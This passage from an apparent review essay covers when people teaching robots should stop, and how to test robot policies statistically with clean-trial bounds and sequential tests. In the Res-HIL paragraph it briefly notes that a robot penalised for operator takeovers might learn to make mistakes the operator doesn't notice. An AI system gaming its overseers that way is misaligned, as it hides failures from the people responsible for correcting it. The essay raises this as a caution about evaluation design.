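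If a person is watching a robot and could step in but doesn't, MILE infers that the robot's behaviour was probably acceptable. This can help a robot learn from a small amount of teaching. In a test reported by USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, a robot learned to put an octagonal block through the right hole in a wooden box. Its starting policy couldn't do the task, but it reached 80% success after four rounds of interventions. The inference fails if nobody is watching. If the woman takes a phone call while the arm leaves three mugs half over the edge of the shelf, the software should not count her inaction as approval.

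A teacher who is watching can also be too tolerant. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, a simulated teacher's corrections tailed off too early. A simulated model car followed set routes through simulated homes, choosing at each step from 64 possible paths, each a metre long. The researchers gave each teacher its own preferences, such as keeping the car away from doors, or away from chairs and stairs, so they could calculate how much worse each of the car's choices was than the best one. The threshold for a correction was a difference of 1.0.

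The car's error fell almost to zero when the teacher wanted it to avoid doors, but stayed substantial when the teacher wanted it to avoid chairs and stairs. The researchers then repeated the chairs-and-stairs case with five thresholds between 0 and 1.0. At low thresholds, the car learned roughly what the teacher wanted. As the threshold rose, it increasingly ignored the chairs and stairs and just followed its route.

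In this system, only corrections change the policy, so once every remaining error is below the threshold, the policy stops changing and more practice would not have helped. Stricter teachers got better results but had to make more corrections. At a threshold of 0, the teacher corrected the car whenever its choice differed from the teacher's, even trivially. The researchers recommend a threshold of about 0.25 to 0.5 for this task, but a person can't set her own tolerance to an exact number. The study involved no human teachers and leaves the question of when real people correct a robot to future research.

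Suppose the woman corrects the arm only when it places a mug less than two centimetres from the edge of the shelf. The arm may keep placing mugs two centimetres from the edge for hundreds of trials, although she would prefer the middle. Before she stops teaching, she could run a few trials in which she corrects every flaw that she would point out to a person doing the same job. If she then makes many corrections, her earlier silence was weak evidence that the arm had learned what she wanted.

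### Taking over less and less

Much of the recent work on real robots combines interventions with reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error from rewards. Several newer systems compare themselves with HIL-SERL, the system with the 3D mouse from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Training a robot with it takes five steps:

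1. People steer the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and train an image classifier to tell them apart.
2. They record 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises, and earns a reward whenever the classifier detects a success. An operator takes over when the robot gets stuck or into trouble.
4. Training continues until the policy converges.
5. The researchers test the finished policy, usually in 100 trials from varied starting positions.

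Most tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a computer, took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, while fitting a timing belt took six. In the final tests, the robot succeeded in every trial of every task.

The instructions give no number that defines convergence, so whoever is running the training has to judge it. The main evidence is the success rate, the time each trial takes, and the *takeover rate*:

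$$\text{takeover rate} = \frac{\text{steps under human control}}{\text{all steps}}$$

In the tasks for which the paper plots these figures, the takeover rate eventually fell to zero and the success rate rose to 100%, both averaged over 20 trials. Together, these results are good evidence because the robot was succeeding without help, though either one alone can be misleading.

The success rate is misleading if the operator keeps rescuing the robot, as with the screwdriver bit. The researchers also trained robots with HG-DAgger, an older method that imitates the operator's corrections instead of learning from rewards. The operator took over often, and these interventions usually led to success. The paper warns that the recorded success rate therefore probably overstated what the policy could do. In tests, the HG-DAgger policy for the memory card succeeded only 29% of the time.

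The takeover rate can be misleading because it measures time, not failures. Suppose each of the woman's trials takes 30 seconds, and in one trial out of three she grabs the arm for three seconds to save a falling mug. Her takeover rate is 3.3%, which suggests the arm hardly needs her, but without her it would drop a mug in a third of its trials. The share of trials in which she took over would show this. *ReF-HIL* (2026), whose tasks include unscrewing a bottle cap, uses a measure of this kind, counting a trial as an autonomous success only if the robot completes it without intervention.

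The takeover rate also depends on the operator's habits. HIL-SERL's operators deliberately intervened less as training went on. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affected the results, so it sets out a procedure for operators. The operator completes the first three to five trials by hand. After that, if the robot goes badly wrong, the operator lets it explore until the trial times out, and steps in early only if it keeps going badly wrong. Under this procedure, a trial in which the robot fails completely can have a takeover rate of zero. One person did all the training, and according to the paper, operators can't follow the procedure strictly in practice.

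On some tasks, the operator can't usefully take over. HIL-SERL also trained a robot to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The researchers considered live corrections impractical for this task, so they gave the robot 30 demonstrations instead. The takeover rate for such a task would be zero from the first trial, even if the robot kept knocking the tower over.

A clumsy operator can raise the intervention rate, so some of the time spent in control may reflect the operator's difficulties as well as the robot's. Measured against the shortest way of doing the task, all eight supervisors in *Q-OIL* were less efficient when intervening than when demonstrating. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples because such robots are hard to control remotely.

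Automating interventions makes the rate of human takeovers harder to interpret. The software that Deng and colleagues trained to step in for the operator reduced human takeovers. But a robot that relies on software to rescue it isn't ready to work without that software, even if no person has intervened for an hour. For their later system, UniIntervene++, they also report the share of time that the policy was in control and the share that each kind of automated help was, so readers can tell whether the policy has improved or software is only giving the help that people used to give.

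The takeover rate can even become part of the robot's training objective. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of interventions to shape the robot's reward. If the robot loses reward when the operator steps in, it may learn to avoid whatever prompts the intervention. Often that will mean doing the task better, but it could also mean making mistakes the operator doesn't notice.

Training can also end for reasons other than convergence. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software again replaced the operator's interventions. The researchers gave two methods the same training time and compared their success rates. They also measured the shortest training time each method needed to reach 100% success. A time limit makes the comparison fair, but it ends training whether or not the robot is ready. A success target is closer to what a user wants, although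 a robot that has only just reached 100% may have been lucky.

Some robots still fail often when their training ends. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares a new method with HIL-SERL. The new method reached an average success rate of 82.5% after 63 minutes of training, but on the hardest task, an assembly, it reached 62.5% after 122 minutes. HIL-SERL had succeeded in every test in its own paper, but it averaged 58% on these tasks and reached only 10% on the assembly after 140 minutes. A method's record on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to when training on another set will be finished. Averaged over training, the takeover rate was 32.3% for the new method and 47.1% for HIL-SERL. To judge whether a robot is ready, an operator would need the rate for the last few trials, when the policy was close to its final form.

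The best evidence comes from trials in which nobody helps the robot. *ReF-HIL* tests its final policies this way. Deng and colleagues ran 20 test trials per task for their first system and three sets of 20 for UniIntervene++. These tests come after training, so they are evidence for accepting the policy but don't explain why training stopped when it did. An operator could run a few such trials during training to decide whether to continue.

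### The decision that studies leave out

Most of the user studies described so far don't show when people would choose to stop. Pepper's first teachers rated a fixed number of swings, Bıyık and colleagues asked everyone 30 questions, and a rule ended the session in the study by Hindemith and colleagues. Researchers have good reason to do this, because participants are easier to compare when they have all given the same amount of feedback. As a result, much more is known about how robots learn from feedback than about when people decide they have given enough. Knox decided for himself when to stop, but he had designed the method. The people who tuned a hip exoskeleton with a thumbstick also decided for themselves, but they were choosing a setting they liked, not checking whether a robot could do a job.

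Researchers could study the decision to stop teaching with little extra work. They could ask participants to say when they would stop, have them continue to the fixed number of trials anyway, and then test the policies from both points. The difference would show how much stopping early would have reduced performance, or how much of the later teaching was wasted.

| Kind of feedback | What ends the teaching | Typical error |
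|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The teacher switches learning off, or the robot reaches a set number of attempts or successes in a row | The teacher's standard shifts during the session, or she misunderstands what the robot is responding to |
| Comparisons | The robot has asked a fixed number of questions, or the next one isn't worth the effort | The robot knows what the teacher prefers but can't do it reliably, or has missed something she cares about |
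| Corrections | The teacher stops correcting | The teacher is tolerant, tired or not watching, and a poor policy stays as it is |
| Interventions | The operator judges that the policy has converged, or the robot reaches a time limit or success target | The operator takes over less for reasons other than the robot's skill, or rescues hide its failures |

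## How well people can tell what a robot has learned

A teacher who stops because she is satisfied is predicting how the robot will do in trials she hasn't seen. To find out how accurate these predictions are, researchers have to let people stop when they choose, ask how well they expect the robot to do, and then test it. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, did this with 24 people and a humanoid robot called Simon.

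### Teaching Simon what a house is

Simon worked at a table with 24 paper cutouts in four colours, three shapes and two sizes. The teacher placed two of them in front of the robot, one above the other, and told it whether the pair was an example of the concept. A house, for instance, was any pink triangle above any square. The teacher could also test Simon by asking "Is this a house?" The researchers told teachers to continue until they were satisfied that Simon had learned the concept well or thought it had stopped making progress.

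Simon's software considers every possible rule about the colours, shapes and sizes of the two pieces, and keeps the rules that best fit what the teacher has said. A perfect lesson needs only five examples:

1. The teacher shows a house, such as a small pink triangle above a large green square. Each of the six features may or may not matter, so $2^6 = 64$ rules fit.
2. She shows another house that differs in everything irrelevant, such as a large pink triangle above a small yellow square. The two houses have only three features in common, so $2^3 = 8$ rules remain.
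3. She shows three pairs that aren't houses, each with one essential feature changed: a green triangle above a square, a pink circle above a square, and a pink triangle above a circle. Each of these halves the number of rules, which leaves one.

When the robot Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the exact rule. People also overestimated how accurate Simon had become, which Cakmak and colleagues call dangerous because it leads teachers to stop early.

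A teacher can easily miss gaps in what a robot has learned. If she shows Simon plenty of houses (a pink triangle above a square) but never a green triangle above a square, it can't tell whether the triangle has to be pink. Of the 552 possible pairs, 16 are houses and 48 have a triangle of the wrong colour above a square. Simon could identify all 16 houses correctly without the teacher discovering that it can't classify the other 48. Similarly, ten successful trials with the same two mugs don't show whether a robot can handle different ones.

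The size of the overestimate is less certain. The researchers asked people what percentage of future objects Simon would identify correctly, but they measured Simon's accuracy with an F-score, which ignores correct "no" answers. So few of the pairs were houses that a robot answering "no" to everything would be right 97% of the time, yet its F-score would be zero. If the researchers compared people's estimates with the F-score, someone who judged the percentage well could still look overconfident. This doesn't affect the finding that only six of 24 people taught the exact rule.

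Simon was also easier to judge than most robots. A researcher made sure its camera had identified the pieces correctly and entered each spoken sentence by hand, so Simon received every example correctly. It could answer a test question immediately, and the task required no physical skill. A robot arm that drops one mug in five gives its teacher much noisier evidence of what it has learned. The researchers asked people how they had decided to end each session, but the paper doesn't analyse their answers.

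### When the robot asks questions

Each person also taught Simon in three sessions in which it could ask for examples, with requests such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" In one session, it asked after every example. In another, it asked when the teacher's last example had taught it nothing or when few useful examples were left. In the third, it asked only when the teacher invited questions. In all three sessions, more people taught the exact concept than when Simon couldn't ask, and they needed fewer examples. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because everyone taught without questions first, or from differences between the concepts, because each session used a different one.

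People now made the opposite mistake. They underestimated Simon's accuracy and kept teaching after it had learned the concept, so the sessions were not significantly shorter. Simon's questions could suggest that it didn't know the answer even when it did. It could ask for only one piece to change at a time, so it sometimes needed two requests to reach a useful pair and could already classify the pair in between. Several people discovered this when they tested Simon on the pair it had asked about and it answered correctly.

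*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) gives the example of a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To find out, it shows its owner several movements at different heights, even if some of them put the dishes in the wrong place. The owner sees this and concludes that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes belong. The example is illustrative, not experimental, but it shows how a question that helps the robot learn can mislead the person answering it.

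Underestimating a robot usually does less harm than overestimating it, since the teacher loses half an hour rather than a shelf of mugs. A robot's questions can make the teacher pay less attention. One participant found the session with constant questions "really easy because I didn't have to think", and Cakmak and colleagues warn that a teacher who lets the robot run the lesson may stop keeping track of what it knows. The teacher is then less likely to notice if the robot stops asking too soon.

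Another option is to teach people how to teach the robot. Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, found that people without instructions fell short of the best possible teaching in several ways, but taught much faster when they used the optimal strategy. Instruction is useful here because anyone can follow the five-example lesson, but few people would think of it themselves.

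### Guessing the rest from a few trials

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, offer a model of how a teacher comes to stop too early. Let $B$ be all the situations that the task includes, such as every place on the shelf where a mug might go, and let $R$ be all the situations that the robot can handle. They define

$$\text{efficacy} = \frac{|R \cap B|}{|B|} \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{efficacy}}{\text{number of demonstrations}}$$

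If the robot can handle 60 of 100 places after four demonstrations, the efficacy is 60% and the efficiency is 15%.

The teacher can't see $R$, so she uses the few attempts she sees and what she expects of a learner to estimate everything else the robot can do. She then demonstrates whatever seems to be missing, or stops if nothing does. She stops while there are still gaps if she overestimates $R$, and keeps giving demonstrations that add little if she underestimates it.

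A person teaching a robot probably bases her expectations on people. Someone who can put a mug in the middle of a shelf can also put it at the end, so a person teaching a child would never check. A robot trained only on the middle may fail at the end, and she can't tell that from its performance in the middle.

In the first of two experiments, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning guided a small robot arm by hand through a flat maze. The arm had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a 20 by 6 centimetre starting area, which the researchers divided into 140 test points. In one condition, people gave as many demonstrations as they thought necessary without seeing the arm try the task. Only seven of the 30 got reasonably good results, and people tended to give too few demonstrations.

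In another condition, people saw a picture of the maze after each demonstration, with the arm's predicted paths in green if they would succeed and red if they would fail. Everyone then got close to full coverage. Median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%, about 1.8 times as high, although the paper calls it a 180% improvement. The paper doesn't mention varying the order of the conditions, so practice may again have helped.

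Most people can teach well when the picture shows them the gaps. But they don't have to make the judgement a teacher normally makes, because the picture shows them almost all of $R$. Nobody can draw such a picture for a kitchen arm that has to cope with different mugs, lighting and clutter.

The second experiment was closer to ordinary teaching. The researchers recruited 36 workers at a plant nursery. Each person taught a full-sized robot arm to pick unhealthy plants out of a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. They had three sessions, which ended when they decided they had given enough demonstrations or after 15 minutes. One attempt by the robot took about 25 seconds, so testing every plant would have taken more than 40 minutes.

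The researchers divided people into four groups of nine, which differed in what they saw the robot do while they were teaching:

| What the teacher saw | Mean efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Positions left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts until the session was over | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating the plant just demonstrated | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Plants that the teacher chose, when she wanted | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
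| The four corners and the centre, after every demonstration | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

People who chose their own tests did little better than people who saw nothing until the end. Sena and Howard conclude that beginners can't be expected to know how to test a robot without training. Having the robot repeat the same plant didn't help much either, since it shows only that the robot can copy. It may help people catch slips, though, since nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant by mistake, while the other groups each did so three or four times.

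The group that saw the corners and the centre had by far the highest efficiency, but it also left the most plants uncovered. Sena and Howard suggest that these people either stopped too early or ran out of time. Five attempts at 25 seconds each take just over two minutes, so nobody in this group could fit more than seven demonstrations into a session. Efficiency is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations, and early demonstrations usually add the most, so a group that can give only a few will tend to have high efficiency. The tests seem to have helped people choose useful demonstrations, but the experiment doesn't show that they finished with better robots.

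Efficacy matters more than efficiency to someone deciding when to stop teaching. A robot that covers 60% of the shelf after two demonstrations was taught efficiently, but it isn't ready.

The woman can still use the idea. Before she starts teaching, she could choose five test positions, such as the two ends of the shelf, the middle, and the nearest and farthest places on the table, and then test the arm at all five before she decides to stop. These trials can show that the arm has never learned to reach the left-hand end of the shelf, though five are too few to show how often it fails.

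### Better than before

People also judge a robot against its own past. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. They told online participants that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog then behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. After each step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise).

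The first step of the third round was therefore identical for everyone. People gave it an average of +9.8 if they had seen a bad dog, −18.3 if they had seen an alright dog, and −10.8 if they had seen a good dog.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the *advantage function*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how well the robot is expected to do if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is how well it is expected to do if it follows $\pi$ from the first action in $s$. The difference, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is how much better $a$ is than the robot's usual behaviour.

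Suppose the woman values a dropped mug at 0, a mug near the edge of the shelf at 6 and a mug in the middle at 10. If the arm usually drops mugs, she gives +6 for one left near the edge. If it usually leaves them near the edge, she gives 0 for another one there, and if it usually puts them in the middle, she gives −4 for one near the edge. An arm that always leaves mugs near the edge therefore gets 0, and so does an arm that always puts them in the middle. If her feedback follows this model, it fades when the arm becomes consistent, whether or not the arm places mugs well.

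This can work well for teaching, because it rewards each step towards the goal, but it is a bad way to decide when to stop. After an evening of dropped mugs, one that stays on the shelf feels like a success, and the woman may accept an arm that she would have rejected if it had started at that level. This is an inference from the experiment, since the researchers asked people to reward or punish a step, not to judge whether the dog was good enough. The simplest protection is to write down what counts as a success before the teaching starts, when the arm's failures haven't yet lowered anyone's expectations.

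The same paper reports that a small wheeled robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each, including the time spent checking that the behaviour worked. One of the researchers did the training. The paper presents these results as qualitative and gives no success rates, so readers largely have to trust an expert's judgement that the robot had learned each behaviour.

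### Five hits in eighty swings

In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025) measured both a robot arm's success and its teachers' satisfaction. The teachers, 33 people with no experience of the robot, taught it to hit a golf ball into a hole. The robot made two swings in each of 40 rounds. Fifteen teachers could only say which swing they preferred. The other 18 could also, for example, mark a swing as a model to follow, change the speed or return to a saved swing.

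The group with only comparisons saw a median of five hits in 80 swings and rated their overall satisfaction 3.31 out of 5 on average. The group with the extra controls saw a median of 26.5 hits and gave an average rating of 4.17.

Participants rated their satisfaction with the system as a whole, not with what the arm had learned, so the result doesn't prove that people are satisfied with a robot that misses 15 times out of 16. A person may enjoy a clear screen and a friendly experiment while knowing that the robot is bad at golf. The rating of 3.31 is also only a little above the middle of the scale, and the group with the better robot was more satisfied. The researchers had chosen 40 rounds partly because earlier participants had always seen at least one hit by then, which left them feeling positive about the study. Everyone did all 40 rounds, so no one stopped teaching because they were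 satisfied.

The study gives better evidence about whether people know which of their actions are helping. Participants particularly liked marking a swing as a model to follow and said it helped them reach the goal efficiently, but using it had no measurable relationship with hits. They ranked the control for how much the arm experimented near the bottom and often called it useless, yet turning it down was associated with slightly more hits, as was turning up the speed. These correlations are weak, and the effect of marking a model swing may have appeared only later. Still, if the arm improves, its teacher may credit the wrong part of her teaching and expect too much from it.

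### What the teacher thinks she is teaching

In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) studied the gap between how a robot learns and how its teacher thinks it learns. They recruited 150 people online to teach a virtual robot, RiddleBot, the 13 concepts it needed for a puzzle similar to sudoku. In each of up to 25 rounds, a person showed it three tokens and typed what they meant to teach. RiddleBot ignored the words and learned only from what the tokens had in common, or from a feature in which all three differed. Someone who meant to teach "large" but showed three small tokens would teach it "small".

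Fifty people got a score that compared what they had meant to teach with what RiddleBot had learned. Another 50 found out only whether it had learned anything, and the rest got no score. Everyone also saw RiddleBot attempt the puzzle after every fifth round. On average, the three groups taught it 10.5, 9.5 and 8.9 concepts. The difference between the first two groups only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test for improvement.

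Better teaching didn't come with greater confidence. When asked whether they had a correct idea of how RiddleBot learned, all three groups averaged between 2.1 and 2.3 out of 5, and the most successful group averaged the lowest. People taught it about nine or ten concepts on average, so the statement "I have taught the RiddleBot several concepts" was true for almost everyone, but average agreement ranged only from 2.9 to 3.6. The group told only whether teaching had occurred agreed most strongly, although it taught fewer concepts than the group given the more detailed score. The paper reports no significance tests for these answers, and the gaps between groups are small.

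These people seem to have underestimated what they had achieved, as Simon's teachers did when the robot asked them questions. In both cases, the robot kept showing its teachers what it couldn't do. Simon's teachers overestimated it when they had to find the gaps in its knowledge themselves, and the people in the maze experiment who saw no attempts gave too few demonstrations. This is plausibly because teachers judge a robot by the failures they happen to see. If so, a session with no failures should make a teacher more suspicious of her test, particularly if she chose easy trials.

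### Learning that isn't happening

A robot can appear to be learning when nothing in its software has changed. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 of the 195 works that Baraka and colleagues cite in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*. For each, they compared when the robot's software updated with when it would have seemed to the teacher to update.

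In some of the studies, the robots didn't learn from the interaction. They followed a script or replayed fixed movements, but they looked at the right things and responded at the right moments. Teachers still adapted to them by exaggerating their movements or changing the timing of their demonstrations. Dallas and colleagues call this an illusion of learning, and argue that people infer learning from how a robot behaves because they can't see its software change.

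The conclusion rests on about three studies, and the review isn't presented as systematic. Adapting to a robot also isn't quite the same as believing it has learned. Someone who slows down when a robot looks away may only be trying to get its attention back. But the general problem is real, because many systems update at moments the teacher can't see. The two-armed robot that practised inserting a screwdriver bit got a new policy only after every five successes, so any improvement an operator saw between the second success and the third would have been due to chance.

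People can also make the opposite mistake and think a robot has stopped learning when it is learning too gradually for them to notice. One of the reasons Simon's teachers had for ending a session was that the robot "has stopped making progress", and a teacher who decides this could give up on a robot that is still improving. A display that shows when the policy last changed would help with both mistakes, though it wouldn't show whether the change was for the better.

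### Experienced teachers and newer robots

In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) had 40 students each teach a mobile robot to recognise 25 household objects over five sessions. About 40% of the students said they were familiar with robot programming, but this had no significant effect on the robot's accuracy. Most of the participants studied engineering or computer science, so even those unfamiliar with robot programming were hardly typical of the public.

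The choice of software made a much bigger difference. Half the participants taught a robot that trained only on the objects from the current session and forgot the earlier ones. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how often people retaught objects that the robot had failed to find, although with 20 people in each group they could have missed a moderate one. They measured the robot's accuracy but not what people believed about it, so the study can't show whether the experienced students were better judges. Still, a teacher's correct judgement of her robot can become wrong through no mistake of her own, because the robot may forget earlier objects as it learns new ones. If the woman teaches her robot arm to handle bowls, she should test it on the mugs again.

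None of the robots in these experiments ran a large neural-network policy like the ones that fold laundry for Physical Intelligence. Simon's task had only 552 pairs and the plant-picking robot's had only 100 positions, yet most people taught without finding all the gaps. A policy that works from camera images can fail because of a shadow or a shiny glaze, and no teacher could list everything to try. Large neural-network policies may still be easier to judge if they cope with new objects as people expect.

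## How many successful trials justify stopping

The woman in the kitchen has watched the arm shelve ten mugs in a row. Suppose it still drops a share $p$ of all mugs. It shelves any one mug with probability $1-p$, so the chance of $n$ clean trials (trials without a failure) is

$$P(n \text{ clean trials}) = (1-p)^n$$

An arm that drops one mug in ten gets through ten trials without a drop about 35% of the time, and an arm that drops one in five does so about 11% of the time. Ten clean trials are therefore weak evidence that an arm drops fewer than one mug in five.

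### What a clean run rules out

A clean run does rule out very bad arms, because they would almost never produce one. By convention, "almost never" means 5% of the time or less. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the highest failure rate that the run leaves open:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After ten trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 26%. For 30 or more such trials, $3/n$ is a good approximation of the bound, where $n$ is the number of trials. The table also shows how long the trials would take at the pace of the home-built arm that moved a cube.

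| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 9 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 54 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 4.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 45 hours |

At a failure rate of 1%, a household whose robot arm shelves ten mugs a day would lose one every ten days on average. Most people would want a lower failure rate, but an evening of testing is too short to demonstrate it.

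The bound is a worst case, and the arm may fail much less often. The probability that the failure rate is below 26% depends on what she believed before the trials, so it isn't necessarily 95%. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) assumes that every success rate is equally likely before testing. On that assumption, ten trials without a failure give a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 24%. Someone who knows that newly taught arms usually fail a lot should start by treating high failure rates as more likely, and would then get a figure above 24%.

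Published results can hide this uncertainty. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several general-purpose policies on 100 demonstrations of each task and tested them on real robots. One policy, π0.5, put a mug on a coaster in all 25 trials, and the paper gives its success rate as 100.0 ± 0.0. The 0.0 is the standard error, and the usual formula, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives zero whenever every trial succeeds. Yet a policy that succeeds in all 25 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 11%. Even the 3D-mouse system, which typically succeeded in 100 trials out of 100, could have been failing 3% of the time.

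### When the numbers apply

The calculation assumes that the policy stays the same throughout, that the trials are independent, and that their conditions are a fair sample of those in which the robot will be used.

An evening of teaching breaks the first assumption, because each time the software updates the policy, all the earlier trials become tests of older versions. If the woman counts 45 successes in 60 trials over the evening, her 75% is an average across those versions, not the success rate of any one of them. Some of the failures came from faults she has since corrected, and some of the successes may have come from skills the arm has since lost, because a robot can forget how to handle old objects as it learns new ones. The screwdriver-bit system updated its policy so often that almost none of its recorded successes came from the final version.

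Trials are not independent if they all start the same way. A policy that responds to the same images with the same movements will probably repeat its first success with the same mug in the same place, so ten such trials may provide little more evidence than one. Conditions can also drift during a test, for example when a room gets darker as the sun sets (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, 2024).

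The third assumption matters most. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had a two-armed robot clean up a spill. It succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, but the same policy succeeded in 28% with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. A thousand more trials with the first towel and mug would have made the 80% estimate more precise but would not have revealed the drop to 28%.

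The woman could list her mugs and the places where people leave them, then pick each trial's mug and place at random. This is safer than picking the cases that look difficult because, as Vincent and colleagues point out, human intuition about which changes will harm a policy is often unreliable.

### Waiting for a good run

Suppose a teacher decides to stop as soon as the robot succeeds $r$ times in a row. If its success rate is $s$, the average number of trials this takes is

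$$\frac{1-s^r}{(1-s)\,s^r}$$

If a teacher stops after five successes in a row, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time needs about six trials on average. One that succeeds 80% of the time needs about 10, and one that succeeds half the time needs about 62, which takes roughly an hour with the home-built arm. A patient teacher will accept all three, and because each run ends with the same five successes, only the number of trials distinguishes a good robot from a bad one.

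Similarly, the woman watched all evening and stopped when the arm had a run of ten clean mugs. An arm that drops one mug in five has a 62% chance of producing such a run somewhere in 40 trials. If she had frozen the policy and announced in advance that the next ten trials would be the test, the same arm would have passed 11% of the time. So even if the policy didn't change during her ten trials, they are much weaker evidence than the 26% bound suggests.

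Vincent and colleagues list "running policy rollouts until enough favorable outcomes are observed" among the practices that invalidate their bounds. Stopping this way would bias the result even if the person judged every trial perfectly. Teachers also tend to stop early because they overestimate what a robot has learned.

Choosing among several versions of a policy has the same effect. Suppose the woman has saved five versions, each of which drops one mug in five, and tests each ten times. There is a 43% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, and she will keep that one. She should test the winner again and count only the new trials.

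### Fixing the test in advance

The person teaching the robot first turns learning off, saves the current policy and tests only that version. If she has to grab the robot's arm during a trial, the trial counts as a failure. If she goes back to teaching afterwards, the count of successful trials restarts from zero.

Next, she decides how many trials to run and how to choose their conditions. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing both down before the first trial. For a 5% bound, she could plan 59 trials and accept the arm only if all of them succeed. This plan often rejects good arms, since one that drops a single mug in a hundred has only a 55% chance of passing. Planning 93 trials and allowing at most one failure gives the same 5% bound and raises that arm's chance of passing to 76%.

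An operator who plans to stop after 59 trials without a failure can't respond to a failure by extending the test to 93 trials and allowing one failure. Either plan alone has at most a 5% chance of accepting an arm that drops 5% of mugs. Switching from one to the other after a failure raises that chance to 7.5%, and each further extension would raise it again.

After the test, she should report an interval as well as a percentage. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the 95% interval for every possible result of ten trials, using the standard Wilson formula. Eight successes give a range of 49% to 94%, and ten give 72% to 100%. These ranges overlap so much that ten trials can't reliably show whether an arm that scored ten is better than one that scored eight.

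Someone deciding whether a robot is good enough needs only a lower bound on its success rate, so Vincent and colleagues calculate one. The best-known method, Clopper–Pearson, gives a lower bound of 74% after ten successes in ten trials, which is equivalent to the 26% upper bound on the failure rate. Their own method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This makes the bound tighter on average, so fewer trials are needed, but two people with identical results would report different bounds, which might be hard to explain to a customer.

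Simulation could reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to calculate an interval for the real success rate. This method may suit a company that already has a simulator of its robot, but the woman has no simulated kitchen.

### Tests that allow an early stop

Fixing the number of trials in advance wastes effort when the answer is obvious early on. A *sequential test* lets the evaluator check the results after every trial and stop when they are clear enough, because its threshold accounts for the repeated checks.

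A simple stopping rule for the mugs is based on a method that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. Suppose the woman wants to reject any arm that drops at least one mug in five, and hopes that hers drops only one in 20.

1. She freezes the policy and starts with a score of 1.
2. After each success, she multiplies the score by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19.
3. After each failure, she multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.
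4. If the score reaches 20, she accepts the arm.

For an arm that drops exactly one mug in five, the score stays level on average, because $0.8 \times 1.1875 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 1$. For a worse arm, it tends to shrink. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long she continues. But the same arm is certain to produce five successes in a row eventually.

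The evaluator can accept the robot after 18 trials without a failure, and each failure adds about eight to the number of successes she needs. A fixed-length test of the same claim would need 14 clean trials, so being free to stop at any point requires four more. To rule out a failure rate of 5% while hoping for 1%, she would need 73 clean trials, compared with 59 for a fixed-length test.

She can also give up at any time, because rejecting an arm early can't lead her to accept a bad one. Nguyen and colleagues stopped testing one policy on a drawer after a single trial for safety reasons, and scored the 24 trials they didn't run as failures.

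Laboratories more often want to know which of two policies is better. They commonly run a fixed number of trials, and if the result is unclear, it is tempting to add more. Snyder and colleagues showed in simulation that repeating a standard fixed-size test as the results come in produces too many false discoveries. Their alternative, STEP, works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses an acceptable risk of a false result, such as 5%, and the most trials she is willing to run.
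2. Software spreads this risk evenly over all the possible stopping points. With a maximum of 50 trials per policy, each one gets 0.1 percentage points.
3. For each stopping point, the software works out which combinations of successes would be rare enough, if the new policy were no better, to justify stopping within that allowance.
4. The evaluator runs one trial of each policy, looks up the totals so far, and either declares a winner or continues. If she reaches the maximum without a winner, the result is undecided.

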